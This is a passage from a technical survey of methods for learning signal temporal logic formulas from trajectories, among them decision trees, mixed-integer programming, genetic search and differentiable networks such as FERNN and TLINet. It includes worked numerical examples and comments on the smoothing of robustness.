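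So the answer is the shortest formula with an error below 10 per cent, apart from any that the signature test skips by mistake. It need not be the most accurate. In one test the trajectories were speeds of a simulated train, with 50 normal runs and 50 runs with failed brakes for training. The search stopped at its fifth structure, a speed limit of 34.26 m/s over the first 100 seconds, after 32 seconds of computing. The formula misclassified 5 per cent of the training runs, and the program never checked whether a longer one would do better. (The paper prints the formula as G[0,100](x > 34.2579), but normal trains cruise at about 25 m/s, so the inequality must point the other way.)

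Most of the other tests were just as easy. A harder one was to tell 10 upward steps from 18 other signals. The search found (x < −10.31) and F[0,39.58](x > −8.75), which means that the signal starts low and later rises. This formula has length 4, and finding it took 48 structures and 74 minutes, about a minute and a half per structure. At that pace, the 800 structures shorter than the ship formula would take about 20 hours. Signatures cut the running time by about a fifth at best, though Mohammadinejad and colleagues expect larger savings for longer formulas.

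TeLEx, the template-fitting program for positive examples, later gained a similar structure search. According to Bartocci and colleagues, it starts with short F, G and "until" formulas and fits each using the tightness score. It then discards the poor ones and extends the rest with another time operator or an "or". At first it keeps a varied set, including some formulas that the examples violate, and becomes stricter as it goes on.

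### Decision trees made of small templates

The decision-tree method that Bombara, Vasile and colleagues introduced in 2016 classifies trajectories with a series of short STL formulas instead of fitting one long formula as a whole. Each branching point in the tree tests whether a trajectory satisfies one of these formulas. Trajectories that satisfy it go left and the others go right. Each group is then tested against another formula or reaches a leaf, which assigns a class.

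The questions come from a list of small templates, which Bombara calls primitives. First-level primitives are a single F or G over one threshold, which gives the eight structures already counted for the ships. Second-level primitives put a G directly inside an F or the reverse, which allows statements such as "x drops below c and stays there for a while". At each node the program fits all eight templates and keeps the best. A first-level primitive has three numbers to fit and a second-level one has four, however long the whole formula becomes. The number of trajectories also shrinks from node to node. Users who know the system can add their own templates.

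To choose the best template, the program scores each one by how well its question separates the classes. In the speed example, the three normal runs peak at 27, 29 and 31 and the three faulty ones at 36, 40 and 28. Only the run that peaks at 28 never stops. Before any question, half the runs are faulty, so guessing the same class for all six gets three wrong.

G(speed < 33.5) sends the two speeding runs to the right. The left group has three normal runs and one faulty run, so labelling them all normal gives one error. The split reduces the errors from three in six to one in six, and this reduction of 0.33 is the misclassification gain. F(speed < 1) would only reduce them to two in six, so the program chooses G(speed < 33.5). The alternative score, information gain, is similar but uses entropy to measure how mixed each group is.

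Like the MCR, neither score distinguishes a good threshold from a bad one if both split the runs in the same way. Bombara therefore also defines versions that weight each run in proportion to the absolute value of its robustness. At c = 33.5, the normal runs have weights 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5, and the faulty runs have weights 2.5, 6.5 and 5.5, for a total of 28. The normal class has the smaller weight before the split, 13.5, and the one misplaced run has a weight of 5.5 after it, so the gain is (13.5 − 5.5)/28.

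| c | Misclassification gain | Gain with robustness weights |
|---|---|---|
| 31.1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 33.5 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 36 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Weighting makes the score highest at the middle threshold, which has the widest margin, but it also makes the score sensitive to extreme runs. If the fastest run had peaked at 400 instead of 40, its weight would dominate, and the weighted gain would be highest at c = 211.5. This threshold accepts the faulty run that peaks at 36. Any c between 31 and 36 would reject that run, and the unweighted gain would still be highest in that range.

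The right branch now holds only faulty runs, so it becomes a leaf. On the left, F(speed < 1) separates the three normal runs from the run that never stops, and the tree is complete.

To turn a tree into a formula, the program follows every path that ends in a normal leaf. It joins the questions along the path with "and", putting "not" before a question wherever the path goes right. Then it joins the paths with "or". This tree has only one normal leaf, and the path to it goes left twice, so the formula is:

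G(speed < 33.5) and F(speed < 1)

Larger trees produce longer formulas. One that Bombara learned from the ship tracks is

(P1 and P2) or (not P1 and ((P3 and P4 and P5) or (not P3 and P6)))

where the six parts are:

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| P1 | G[224,280](x ≤ 18) |
| P2 | G[14.2,125](y > 22) |
| P3 | F[109,277](y > 30.6) |
| P4 | G[279,293](x ≤ 19.2) |
| P5 | F[77.8,107](x > 41) |
| P6 | F[258,283](x ≤ 29.5) |

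"P1 and P2" is easy to read. It means that the ship stays in port late in the recording and keeps away from the island earlier. The rest is hard to follow. In a similar formula, Bombara traced the second half to some normal ships that stopped just past the passage and never reached port. A tree with d levels of questions can have up to 2^d − 1 nodes, so five levels allow up to 31 primitives. Without a depth limit, the program can keep splitting until each leaf holds a single trajectory, and the formula then only lists the training data.

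Bombara's remedies are to stop growing the tree at a fixed depth or when 99 per cent of the trajectories at a node share a class, or to grow a large tree and prune it using separate data. Training with first-level primitives took about a minute on each split of the 2,000 ship tracks. Training with second-level primitives took about five times as long and improved accuracy little on these tracks.

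Bombara and Belta's *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to grow the same trees while data are still arriving. Choosing a node too early would force the program to rebuild everything under it. The method therefore collects trajectories at a leaf until the best template's gain exceeds the second best's by z/√(2n), where n is the number of trajectories at the leaf and z depends on the desired certainty that the best template will stay the best. For 95 per cent certainty z is 1.645, so the margin is 0.08 with 200 trajectories and 0.04 with 800. After 420 ships, the method had produced a formula with three primitives and a misclassification rate of 2.5 per cent. Data from later ships lowered the rate only slightly and made the formula longer.

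In another version, Bombara scores each question without labels, by how similar the trajectories in each group are to one another. On the ship tracks this produced three clusters, which matched normal ships and the two kinds of abnormal ship. The formula for the normal cluster was F[16.3,280](x ≤ 24.83) and G[0,262](y > 20.66). It has the same structure as the formula that TLINet learned with labels, and it misclassified 0.79 per cent of the ships in a separate test set.

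### Choosing the whole tree at once

Growing a tree one node at a time is greedy, because the program picks the best question at each node and never revisits it. Finding the best tree overall is much harder (NP-complete), but a greedy choice that reduces errors early can lead to more errors later. On the ship tracks, misclassification gain had a lower error rate than information gain after one level of questions (19 per cent against 23 per cent), but a higher one after three levels (1.3 per cent against 0.8 per cent).

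Liang, Cardona and colleagues (2024) choose all the nodes of the decision tree together in *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification*. They write the task as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the unknowns must meet linear conditions and some must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can find the best solution, given enough time.

They picture the tree as a network of pipes. Every trajectory is one unit of flow, which enters at a source above the top node and tries to reach a sink connected to all the nodes. The conditions are as follows:

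- Each node inside the tree holds either one template or one class. The nodes in the bottom layer hold only classes.
- A node with a template also has one time window, chosen from a list of all the possible windows, and a threshold that can be any number.
- A trajectory that satisfies the node's formula can only flow left, and one that violates it can only flow right.
- A trajectory can leave for the sink only at a node whose class matches its label.

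A misclassified trajectory has no route to the sink, so it never enters the network. The total flow therefore equals the number of correctly classified trajectories, which the solver maximizes.

The conditions have to be linear, but robustness contains minimums and maximums, so Liang and colleagues compute these in advance. Changing the threshold of F[a,b](x > c) changes its robustness by the same amount. They therefore compute the robustness at threshold zero for every trajectory, template and window, and the solver only has to shift it by the threshold. They also drop half of the first-level templates. F(x ≥ c) is the negation of G(x < c), so testing one is equivalent to testing the other with the left and right branches swapped.

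The length of the window list limits this method. A recording of 61 steps has 1,891 windows, and one of 275 steps has 37,950. For nested operators the list contains pairs of windows, and even 15 steps allow up to 14,400 pairs. Liang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, and the one that needed nested operators had recordings of 15 steps.

The first dataset was the ship tracks, with trees of up to two levels. One result had two questions. Ships that satisfy F[13,59](y ≤ 23.168) are abnormal. Of the others, ships that satisfy F[50,59](x ≥ 25.483) are abnormal, and the rest are normal. The path to the normal leaf goes right twice, so the formula is "not F[13,59](y ≤ 23.168) and not F[50,59](x ≥ 25.483)". With each "not" moved inwards, this becomes:

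G[13,59](y > 23.168) and G[50,59](x < 25.483)

Liang and colleagues interpret the second part to mean that normal ships eventually enter the harbour between steps 50 and 59, but it requires a ship to be past the line for that whole period. A ship that crosses it at step 55 therefore counts as abnormal, while TLINet's formula, F[55,60](x < 25.89), allows it. Mistakes like this are easy to make with trees, because the formulas at the nodes often describe the opposite of the class of interest.

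The second dataset had 200 signals of 275 steps from a simulated nuclear plant, in four classes. A tree with three levels classified all of them correctly. It used all seven questions that three levels allow, and the formulas for two of the classes each joined three paths with "or". One question was whether the signal is below 0.69 at the single step 210, which looks more like a quirk of these signals than a general rule. For the last dataset, Liang and colleagues made 300 signals, of which 100 were triangular waves and the others were waves with flat tops or constant values. Two nested questions separated the triangular waves from the rest without errors.

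The perfect scores on the second and third datasets are on the same signals that the solver used, so they do not show how the formulas would do on new ones. Liang and colleagues also include a setting, λ, for trading accuracy against the number of questions, but set it to zero in all three studies. (The objective in the paper adds λ times the number of questions to a quantity that the solver maximises, which would reward larger trees. A penalty needs a minus sign.)

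### Boosted trees and genetic search

Another way to avoid a deep tree is to grow several shallow ones. In boosting, each new tree is trained with more weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong, and the final classification is a vote in which more accurate trees count more. *Classification of Time-Series Data Using Boosted Decision Trees* by Aasi, Vasile and colleagues (2022) applies this to STL. Liang and colleagues used these boosted "concise" trees as their baseline on the ship tracks and report that their own method did better.

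Even when each tree is short, the STL formula for their vote may not be. With three equally weighted trees whose formulas are A, B and C, a trajectory is normal if at least two of the formulas hold. In STL this is "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)", which uses each formula twice. With five equally weighted trees, the "or" joins ten combinations of three formulas. A reader has to work with either the list of weights or the kind of long formula that shallow trees were supposed to avoid.

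Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, search all of STL, including "until", with a genetic algorithm. They start with a set of random structures and fit the numerical parameters of each. The better half become parents. The algorithm makes new formulas by swapping parts between two parents, such as the left side of an "and" in one and an F formula in the other, or by changing one part of a parent at random. It then fits the new formulas, merges them with the old set and keeps those with the best scores, which include a penalty for length. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

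The score is the average robustness of the good trajectories minus that of the bad ones, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. Unlike a count of errors, it can rank two formulas that separate the data equally well, but it can't be used to choose a threshold. In the speed example with five runs, raising c in G(speed < c) by 1 adds 1 to every run's robustness. The averages stay 9 apart and the standard deviations do not change, so c = 33.5 and c = 300 get the same score. A formula that scores well may therefore be true of all the runs, and a further step then has to shift its threshold to a point between the two classes.

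Nenzi and colleagues fit the numbers in each formula by building a statistical model of the score from the values tried so far, then trying values where the predicted score is high or uncertain. They run this method only briefly for each formula to save time. They tested the program on ship tracks and on breathing recordings from ventilated patients in intensive care. They found it about as fast and accurate as decision trees, with generally shorter formulas. Unlike enumeration, genetic search does not guarantee that no shorter formula exists.

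### Constraint solvers and timed events

For logics without measurements, researchers have used general-purpose solvers to search for formulas. Bartocci and colleagues describe a method by Neider and Gavran that learns formulas about the order of events. It translates the learning task into a series of yes-or-no problems for a satisfiability solver and finds the smallest formula that agrees with all the examples. A second version combines the solver with decision trees, so it can handle more data but no longer guarantees the smallest formula.

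*On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) extends this kind of learning to events with exact times. Metric interval temporal logic has operators with time bounds, like STL, but its basic statements are events that either happen or do not, such as "the job is finished". To use it on speeds or positions, one would first have to choose thresholds that turn the measurements into events, and those thresholds are part of what an STL learner is supposed to find.

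Ho and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that starts a job and later finishes it. In a good recording this takes 3.5 time units and in a bad one 12.5. The events come in the same order, so no formula about order alone can separate the two. The program looks for pairs like this, picks a whole number between the two delays, and uses it to make a new statement such as "the job finishes within 4 time units". It adds the statement to the list of events and repeats this until every good recording differs from every bad one in the order of events alone. Then it discards the times and passes the data to an existing learner for untimed formulas. Ho and colleagues prove that this always succeeds if some timed automaton, a standard kind of state machine with clocks, can separate the two sets.

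The guarantee covers only the given recordings. On a model of a railway crossing, the untimed learner failed once there were 300 recordings of each class. With the list of added statements reduced to the minimum, it handled 600 of each in about 13 minutes altogether but failed at 750. The reduced list also made the formulas longer, with about 64 operators on average instead of 37 in the runs with up to 100 recordings of each class. When Ho and colleagues checked these formulas on 10,000 new recordings, the best classified 94.5 per cent correctly, and the ones from reduced lists did worse.

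## Learning the structure by gradient descent

The search methods score one candidate formula at a time, whereas differentiable inference puts many candidate structures into a single neural network and adjusts the network until it computes the robustness of one good formula. Stlcg had already shown that gradient descent can fit the thresholds of a fixed template. The newer methods also turn the choice between G and F, or between one predicate and another, into a number that gradient descent can adjust.

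Fronda and Abbas (2022), in *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, argue that picking a structure first and then fitting its numbers can miss formulas that adjusting both together would find. Their method also does not require monotone parameters or restrict formulas to a form such as cause and effect. Li and colleagues argue that decision-tree methods scale poorly to large datasets and deep trees, whereas a network can process many trajectories at once on a graphics processor with standard software.

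Both groups also stress that the trained network is itself the formula. Each part of the network computes the robustness of one part of the formula, so the user can read the formula from the parameters without a separate explanation.

### Weighted formulas

Yan and Julius (2021), in *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, built a network in which each neuron represents part of a formula and outputs how strongly the input satisfies that part. The formulas are in weighted STL, where parts with higher weights have more influence on the result. They trained the network to predict whether an office room was occupied, and used two techniques to reduce the number of weights. *Neuro-symbolic Models for Interpretable Time Series Classification using Temporal Logic Description* (2022) uses the weights to express how important each time step and condition is.

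A weighted formula is harder to read than an ordinary one. If a G operator covers four steps with weights 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05, it is unclear whether the third step is part of the requirement. Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, and add that Yan and Julius had to fix the time windows in advance. Gang Chen and others built another network, for diagnosing bearing faults, in which a separate neural network predicts the window for each signal, so the formula can differ between signals.

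Some of this early work also learned the structure and the parameters separately. Baharisangari, Hirota and colleagues (2021), in *Weighted Graph-Based Signal Temporal Logic Inference Using Neural Networks*, trained one network to learn the operators and then a second to learn the parameters. To get an ordinary STL formula from a single training run, a network needs adjustable weights that end up as yes-or-no choices.

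### FERNN and its choice blocks

Fronda and Abbas call their network FERNN, for "formula extractable recurrent neural network". Each cell computes the robustness of one operator, so the values the network stores while reading a recording have a fixed meaning. The cells for predicates, "not", "and" and "or" follow the usual robustness rules, and the cells for time operators also use their own previous output.

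| Cell | Output at each step |
|---|---|
| φ at some point so far | the larger of φ's robustness now and the cell's previous output |
| φ at every point so far | the smaller of φ's robustness now and the cell's previous output |
| φ since ψ | the smaller of φ's robustness now and m, where m is the larger of ψ's robustness now and the cell's previous output |

If the robustness of φ is 1, −2, 3 and 0.5 at four steps, the "some point so far" cell outputs 1, 1, 3, 3 and the "every point so far" cell outputs 1, −2, −2, −2. These operators look backwards because a recurrent network's output at each step depends only on the inputs up to that step. To learn F and G, Fronda and Abbas feed the network the recording in reverse, so that the last output is the robustness at step 0. Reversing the recording also turns "since" into a form of "until".

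Choice blocks determine the formula's structure. Each block receives the outputs of two or more cells, such as an F cell and a G cell, and passes on only one. Each input has an adjustable weight, and before each calculation the program rounds one weight to 1 and the rest to 0. It also keeps a scale, α, that makes the rounded weights times α as close as possible to the original weights.

Weights of 0.2 and 0.7 can be rounded in two ways. Selecting the first input gives rounded weights of 1 and 0, a best scale of 0.2, and a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49. Selecting the second gives rounded weights of 0 and 1, a best scale of 0.7, and a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. The second is closer, so the block outputs 0.7 times its second input. The scale is positive, so it can't change the verdict.

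Fronda and Abbas also allow the winner to get −1, which stands for "not". (Their published rule picks the largest weight, not the one furthest from zero. With weights −0.9 and 0.3 it would pick the second, although −1 for the first would be a closer match.)

Rounding alone would block learning, because a small change to 0.2 leaves the rounded weights unchanged. The program therefore calculates the output with the rounded weights but applies the corrections to the original ones. Suppose a desired trajectory gives the first input a robustness of 3 and the second −1. The block outputs −0.7, which is too low. Raising the first weight or lowering the second would increase the output. If each correction is a tenth of the input's value, the weights go from 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.5 and 0.6, and then to 0.8 and 0.5, which switches the block to its first input.

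A network with N choice blocks of two options each contains up to 2^N structures. Three blocks that choose between G and F, between x and y, and between "above" and "below" cover the eight simple structures for the ships. Twenty blocks cover about a million, though some are duplicates, since F directly around F means the same as a single F when both cover the whole recording. Gradient descent could reach any of these structures, but it follows only one path and does not compare them all.

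Rounding makes the formula readable but can reduce accuracy. Fronda and Abbas trained each network with and without rounding and describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is true of their train and smartphone data. But on heartbeat recordings, the networks for formulas of length 4, 5 and 6 each misclassified 47 per cent with rounding, and 5, 5 and 9 per cent without it. The more accurate networks blend several formulas, so they cannot be read as a single formula.

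FERNN's operators cover the whole recording by default. To learn a window, Fronda and Abbas give every time step its own weight and round it to either "included" or "excluded", so a window can have gaps, such as one that covers only steps 0 to 1 and 5 to 7. They tested this on artificial signals, where desired signals stay above 0.5 during the interval from 1 to 3 and the others stay below it. The network found the correct window, [1,3], but learned a threshold of 0.42 instead of 0.5. Its MCR was 0.08, although a formula with the right threshold would classify every signal correctly.

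### TLINet's modules

NN-TLI, a network that Li, Cai and colleagues presented in 2022, has four layers in a fixed order: predicates, then F and G, then "and", then "or". Each row in a table of zeros and ones records which parts one "and" joins. With five parts and the rows 1 1 0 0 0 and 0 1 1 1 0, the formula is "(part 1 and part 2) or (part 2 and part 3 and part 4)". Its successor, TLINet, has three kinds of module that the designer can arrange in different orders.

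**Predicate modules** compute a·s − b at every time step, where s is the state and training adjusts a and b. With a = −1 and b = −0.1, the result is 0.1 − s, the robustness of s < 0.1. The designer can force some entries of a to zero so that a predicate involves only one measurement.

**Temporal modules** apply F or G over a window. Two numbers, t1 and t2, set the window, and a time function turns them into a mask with one weight per step. For t1 = 4, t2 = 8 and a recording of 13 steps, the mask is

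0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0

As in STLCG++, the mask has sloping edges. It rises from 0 at t1 − η to 1 at t1, and falls from 1 at t2 to 0 at t2 + η, for a width η set by the designer. If t1 is 4.3 and η is 1, step 4 has a weight of 0.7. Lowering t1 slightly would raise this weight, so the gradient shows whether lowering t1 would help. If η is 0.1, the slope runs only from 4.2 to 4.3, so no step lies on it and t1 gets no gradient. A small η therefore gives a sharp window but often keeps the bounds from moving.

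The time function has two parameters regardless of the recording's length, whereas FERNN has one weight per time step. Li, Cai and colleagues regard a separate weight for each step as a weakness, because it can produce several windows for one operator and make the formula hard to write down. Fronda and Abbas present such windows, with gaps between them, as an advantage of their method.

An inner window can also run past the end of the recording. TLINet then pads the end with the lowest robustness value in the recording, so the padding doesn't affect the maximum. One formula it learned for the waves was G[10,45] F[5,16](y < 0.03). Its last inner window ends at step 61, but the recordings have only 60 steps, so in practice that window is shorter than the formula states.

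The same module can compute F or G because of a switch, κ, that is either 1 or −1:

robustness = κ · max(κ · r)

The expression κ · max(κx), taken over the values x, gives the rule for F or G depending on κ. For the values 1.5, 0.6 and 0.4, κ = 1 gives the maximum, 1.5, which is the rule for F. Setting κ = −1 gives −max(−1.5, −0.6, −0.4) = 0.4, the minimum, which is the rule for G. Training adjusts a probability p between 0 and 1, and κ is 1 if p is at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise. Gradients pass through this rounding as they do in FERNN.

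**Boolean modules** use the same switch to choose between "or" and "and". They also learn a selection probability for each input and drop inputs whose probability ends up below 0.5. During training, a module can average over the possible selections, weighted by their probabilities, which gives smoother gradients than rounding the probabilities.

In all these modules, TLINet replaces the exact maximum with smoothed versions designed to keep its sign.

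### The training objective

TLINet's main objective is the hinge loss. For a trajectory with label c, which is 1 or −1, and robustness r, it is

max(0, ε − c·r) − γε

The product c·r is positive when the formula classifies the trajectory correctly. The first term is the same margin penalty that can fit a template, with ε as the margin. The second term rewards a larger ε.

In the speed example with five runs, the smallest c·r for the formula G(speed < 33.5) is 2.5, so margins up to 2.5 have no penalty. Raising the margin to 3 would leave two runs short by 0.5 each, adding 0.2 to the average penalty and 0.5γ to the reward. So if γ is below 0.4, the best solution is a threshold of 33.5 and a margin of 2.5. Unlike the MCR, this loss has a single best threshold.

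This only works if training adjusts ε along with the other parameters. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (Chen, Giustini and colleagues, 2026) uses TLINet with ε fixed at 0.1. The second term is then a constant, so training does not favor 33.5 over other thresholds that satisfy the margin.

The TLINet paper also gives the exponential loss, e^(−c·r), as an alternative, and NN-TLI uses it too. This loss grows so fast for errors that a trajectory on the wrong side by 6.5 has a loss of 665, so a single mislabelled recording can dominate training. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* keeps TLINet as the learner but trains it with a logistic loss, a smooth curve that also penalizes errors.

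Li and colleagues add penalties to the hinge loss to make the formula readable:

- **Sparsity:** the number of parts that the Boolean modules select. This favours short formulas.
- **Binarising:** the sum of p(1 − p) over the probabilities. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1, so it pushes each probability towards a definite choice.

The designer sets the weight of each penalty. The binarising penalty pushes p toward 0 or 1, whichever is closer, so giving it a large weight may settle a choice before the thresholds are good enough for that choice to be evaluated reliably.

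NN-TLI instead shortens its formula after training. It removes the selected parts one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the MCR. If either of two parts would suffice without the other, it drops the one it tests first. The testing order can therefore determine which of two equally accurate formulas the user sees.

### Reading the formula off the network

A small example network has three predicate modules, each followed by its own temporal module, and a final Boolean module. The following values are made up to match the ship formula from TLINet.

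| Module | Trained values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate 1 | a = (−1, 0), b = −25.89 | x < 25.89 |
| Predicate 2 | a = (0, 1), b = 23.77 | y > 23.77 |
| Predicate 3 | a = (1, 0), b = 11 | x > 11 |
| Temporal 1 | p = 0.97, t1 = 55, t2 = 60 | F[55,60] |
| Temporal 2 | p = 0.02, t1 = 0, t2 = 16 | G[0,16] |
| Temporal 3 | p = 0.80, t1 = 20, t2 = 40 | F[20,40] |
| Boolean | p = 0.01, selections 0.99, 0.98, 0.03 | "and" of the first two |

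The Boolean module drops the third part, F[20,40](x > 11), and the remaining parts give

F[55,60](x < 25.89) and G[0,16](y > 23.77)

Suppose a ship's lowest x between steps 55 and 60 is 24, and its lowest y up to step 16 is 25. The two parts have robustness 1.89 and 1.23. With exact minimums and maximums, the network would output 1.23, and the ship counts as normal.

Li and colleagues prove that each setting of the zeros and ones corresponds to exactly one STL formula, but many networks can encode the same formula. A large network can produce a short formula. In one illustration, a network with two predicate modules, four temporal modules and three Boolean modules reduces to G[0,10] F[3,7](x < −0.7).

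### How template-free the networks are

Li and colleagues call TLINet "template-free", meaning that it learns the structure of the formula as well as its numbers. But someone still has to choose the number of layers, the type and order of the layers, and the number of modules in each. Chen and colleagues, who learn requirements for mobile networks from measurements such as latency, describe TLINet as assuming a template. The two descriptions use the word differently. A parametric STL template has a single structure, whereas TLINet's layout allows many. Even with its predicates fixed, the small network above can produce 46 structures:

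- One part selected: 3 parts, each with F or G, which makes 6.
- Two parts selected: 3 pairs, 4 ways to assign F and G, and "and" or "or", which makes 24.
- All three selected: 8 ways to assign F and G, and "and" or "or", which makes 16.

However, the layout also rules out many formulas. In the small network each temporal module sees only one predicate, so no formula can require x and y to meet their conditions at the same moment. Li and colleagues needed exactly this for a robot that has to reach a box and avoid an obstacle. The formula they learned was

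F[46,49]((7.98 < x < 11.01) and (8.00 < y < 10.55)) and G[1,49]((x < 3.01) or (x > 6.00) or (y < 3.14) or (y > 4.97))

The first half means that the robot is inside the box at some step from 46 to 49, and the second half means that it stays out of the obstacle at every step. They used a five-layer network for this task and a four-layer network with two temporal layers for the waves.

The order of layers can greatly affect how large a network must be to express a formula. Li, Cai and colleagues state that a large enough NN-TLI can express every formula without nested time operators. But NN-TLI applies F and G before any "or", so it cannot directly express that one of four conditions holds at each step. It would have to treat each of the 49 steps separately and list every way of choosing one condition per step, which makes 4^49 (about 3 × 10^29) combinations.

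The designer arguably does not need to guess the exact structure. A temporal module with the window [0,0] passes its input through unchanged, as does a Boolean module with one selected part. A deep network therefore includes the structures of many shallower ones, and the sparsity penalty can remove the parts that are not needed. Li and colleagues support this with the ship example, where three networks of increasing size all produced an F over x joined by "and" to a G over y.

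That formula is simple, though, and all three networks could express it. For the waves they report a single layout, with two temporal layers because they knew the signals were periodic. Someone without this knowledge would have to try several layouts or start with a larger network. Fronda and Abbas likewise recommend using knowledge of the system to design the network, and they trained a separate FERNN for each formula length from 2 to 6. They also joined these into one network that could select any length up to 6, and it usually selected a short formula.

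TLINet and NN-TLI also leave out "until". Without it, the formula (speed < 34) U[5,20] (x > 100) can be written as "for some step from 5 to 20, x is above 100 at that step and the speed is below 34 at every earlier step". A network would need 16 pairs of temporal modules for this, one pair per step, giving a formula with 32 parts. FERNN has a cell for "since" but seldom selected it.

More recent tools apply gradients to more kinds of formulas and recordings, but not to the choice of structure. *GradSTL* (2025) provides differentiable robustness for all of STL, including "until", and for recordings with uneven time steps. The user still supplies the formula. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for relations between objects, such as "to the left of" or "overlapping", which the linear predicates in TLINet cannot describe directly. It learns distances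 and boundaries from demonstrations.

### Getting stuck in local optima

Gradient descent can stop at a formula that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Structure learning makes this likely because part of the network may have no effect until several of its values change together.

In the six runs of the decision-tree example, the normal cars always stop, and one faulty car stays slow but never stops. Suppose one module has already learned G(speed < 33.5), and another computes F(speed < 50). Every run satisfies the second part by a wide margin, so its value is never the minimum in the "and", and changing 50 to 49 has no effect on any output. The threshold has to fall almost to zero before the second part becomes useful, but an exact minimum provides no gradient to move it there. Smoothing the minimum provides some gradient, but very little for a value that is far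 from the smallest.

Fronda and Abbas found that several of their longer formulas for heartbeat data were poor, either because the bounds were too loose or because training had got stuck. Their example is

not (F(heart rate ≤ 571) and F F(heart rate ≥ −26))

with the thresholds rounded here. They interpret this as a heart rate between about −26 and 571, which would be true of everyone. In fact, the part in brackets is true of everyone, so the formula rejects every recording. About half of the recordings were normal, so it gets about half of them wrong, as does a formula that accepts everything.

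Giving the network fewer operators to choose from can help or hurt. When Fronda and Abbas removed the "since" cells, a network for heartbeat formulas of length 5 improved from an MCR of 0.47 to 0.03, even though the earlier formula had not used "since". This network trained on graded labels, which they computed from another formula's robustness. On the train data with ordinary labels, the same change raised the MCR from 0.03 to 0.50 for lengths 4 and 6. These large changes suggest that the result depended heavily on the path training happened to take.

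TLINet can vary just as much. Chen and colleagues simulated a player of an online game on a mobile network and labelled the recordings with a known formula:

G[0,60](latency < 100) and G[56,60](backlog < 30)

Their network had six predicate modules, six temporal modules and one Boolean module, which is more than enough to express this. But ten training runs on the same 5,000 recordings gave ten different formulas, with accuracies from 47.3 to 84.1 per cent on other recordings. Three of the ten scored exactly 84.1 per cent, including one that was true whenever latency dropped below 154 at least once between steps 19 and 33. The tie may mean that all three accepted every recording and that 84.1 per cent of the recordings were positive. Another run on the same data reached 96.9 per cent, so training could find a good formula.

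In contrast, all five training runs that Li and colleagues report for the waves, each on a different split of the data, reached an MCR of zero. Their layout closely matched the shape of the answer, while Chen and colleagues' network had many spare modules. Chen and colleagues also trained for only 100 passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) had the same problem with the earlier NN-TLI in *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, where a robot learns from expert demonstrations. Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, got stuck in local optima, so they replaced it with dual annealing, which combines random jumps across the whole range of parameters with gradient-based improvement from the points it reaches. Kong and colleagues used a similar method, simulated annealing, to fit the numbers of each candidate,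 but here the search covers structure as well. Liu and colleagues note that the random search needs a lot of computation when the network is large, which weakens the argument that networks scale better than search.

Chen and colleagues instead keep ordinary training and repeat it up to ten times. They discard formulas that are too long or too similar to earlier ones, and use data from many related tasks to set the cut-offs. The procedure then guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, that at least one remaining formula reaches a target accuracy, such as 80 per cent.

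## Whether robustness can be smoothed without changing a formula's verdict

A network such as TLINet learns from the gradient of robustness. With exact robustness, that gradient reaches only one time step of one predicate per trajectory, however long the formula and the recording. The signal 2, 1.1, 0.9, 0, −1 from the first section satisfies F[1,4](x > 1), with robustness 0.1, only because of step 1, so the other steps get no gradient. An "and" likewise passes gradient only to the part with the lowest robustness.

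The decisive step can differ between trajectories, so a large dataset partly makes up for this. It does not help a part of the formula that is not decisive for any trajectory, such as F(speed < 50) in the example of a stuck network. Most training therefore uses smoothed minimums and maximums, like those in stlcg.

Smoothing can change the sign of robustness. The network classifies a trajectory by the sign of its own output, but the user receives the decoded formula, whose verdict follows the sign of exact robustness. If the two signs differ on some trajectories, the network's MCR may differ from the formula's. Smoothed robustness is sound if its sign always matches that of exact robustness.

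### Softmax and log-sum-exp

The most common replacement for the maximum is softmax, a weighted average that gives larger values more weight:

softmax(r) = Σ rᵢ e^(βrᵢ) / Σ e^(βrᵢ)

The scale β controls how strongly the largest value dominates. Li and colleagues apply softmax with β = 1 to the example and compare it with their own sparse softmax:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of x > 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −2 |
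| Softmax weight | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sparse softmax weight | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The softmax average is −0.246, so a network that uses it would classify this satisfying signal as a violation. Setting β = 3 would be just enough to make the average positive for this signal, but no fixed β is large enough for every signal, because the best step could clear the threshold by less than 0.1. A common practice is to raise β gradually during training, so that the approximation is closest at the end.

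Softmax takes an average, which never exceeds the largest value, so for F it errs only by rejecting signals that satisfy the formula. For G, the average is never below the smallest value, so softmax can accept a signal that violates the formula.

Log-sum-exp, the other common choice, has the opposite bias. It replaces the maximum with (1/β) ln Σ e^(βrᵢ), which is at least the true maximum and at most ln(m)/β above it for m values. With β = 1, it gives F[1,4](x > 1) a robustness of 0.92. For F[2,4](x > 1), which the signal violates with robustness −0.1, it gives 0.34.

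Kogkalidis (2026) points out in *Backward through Time, Algebraically* that the error of log-sum-exp also depends on how long a condition lasts. If each of the T steps in a G window has robustness 0.5 and β is 10, the smoothed robustness is 0.5 − ln(T)/10. This is positive for windows of up to 148 steps and negative for longer ones, although every step still has robustness 0.5.

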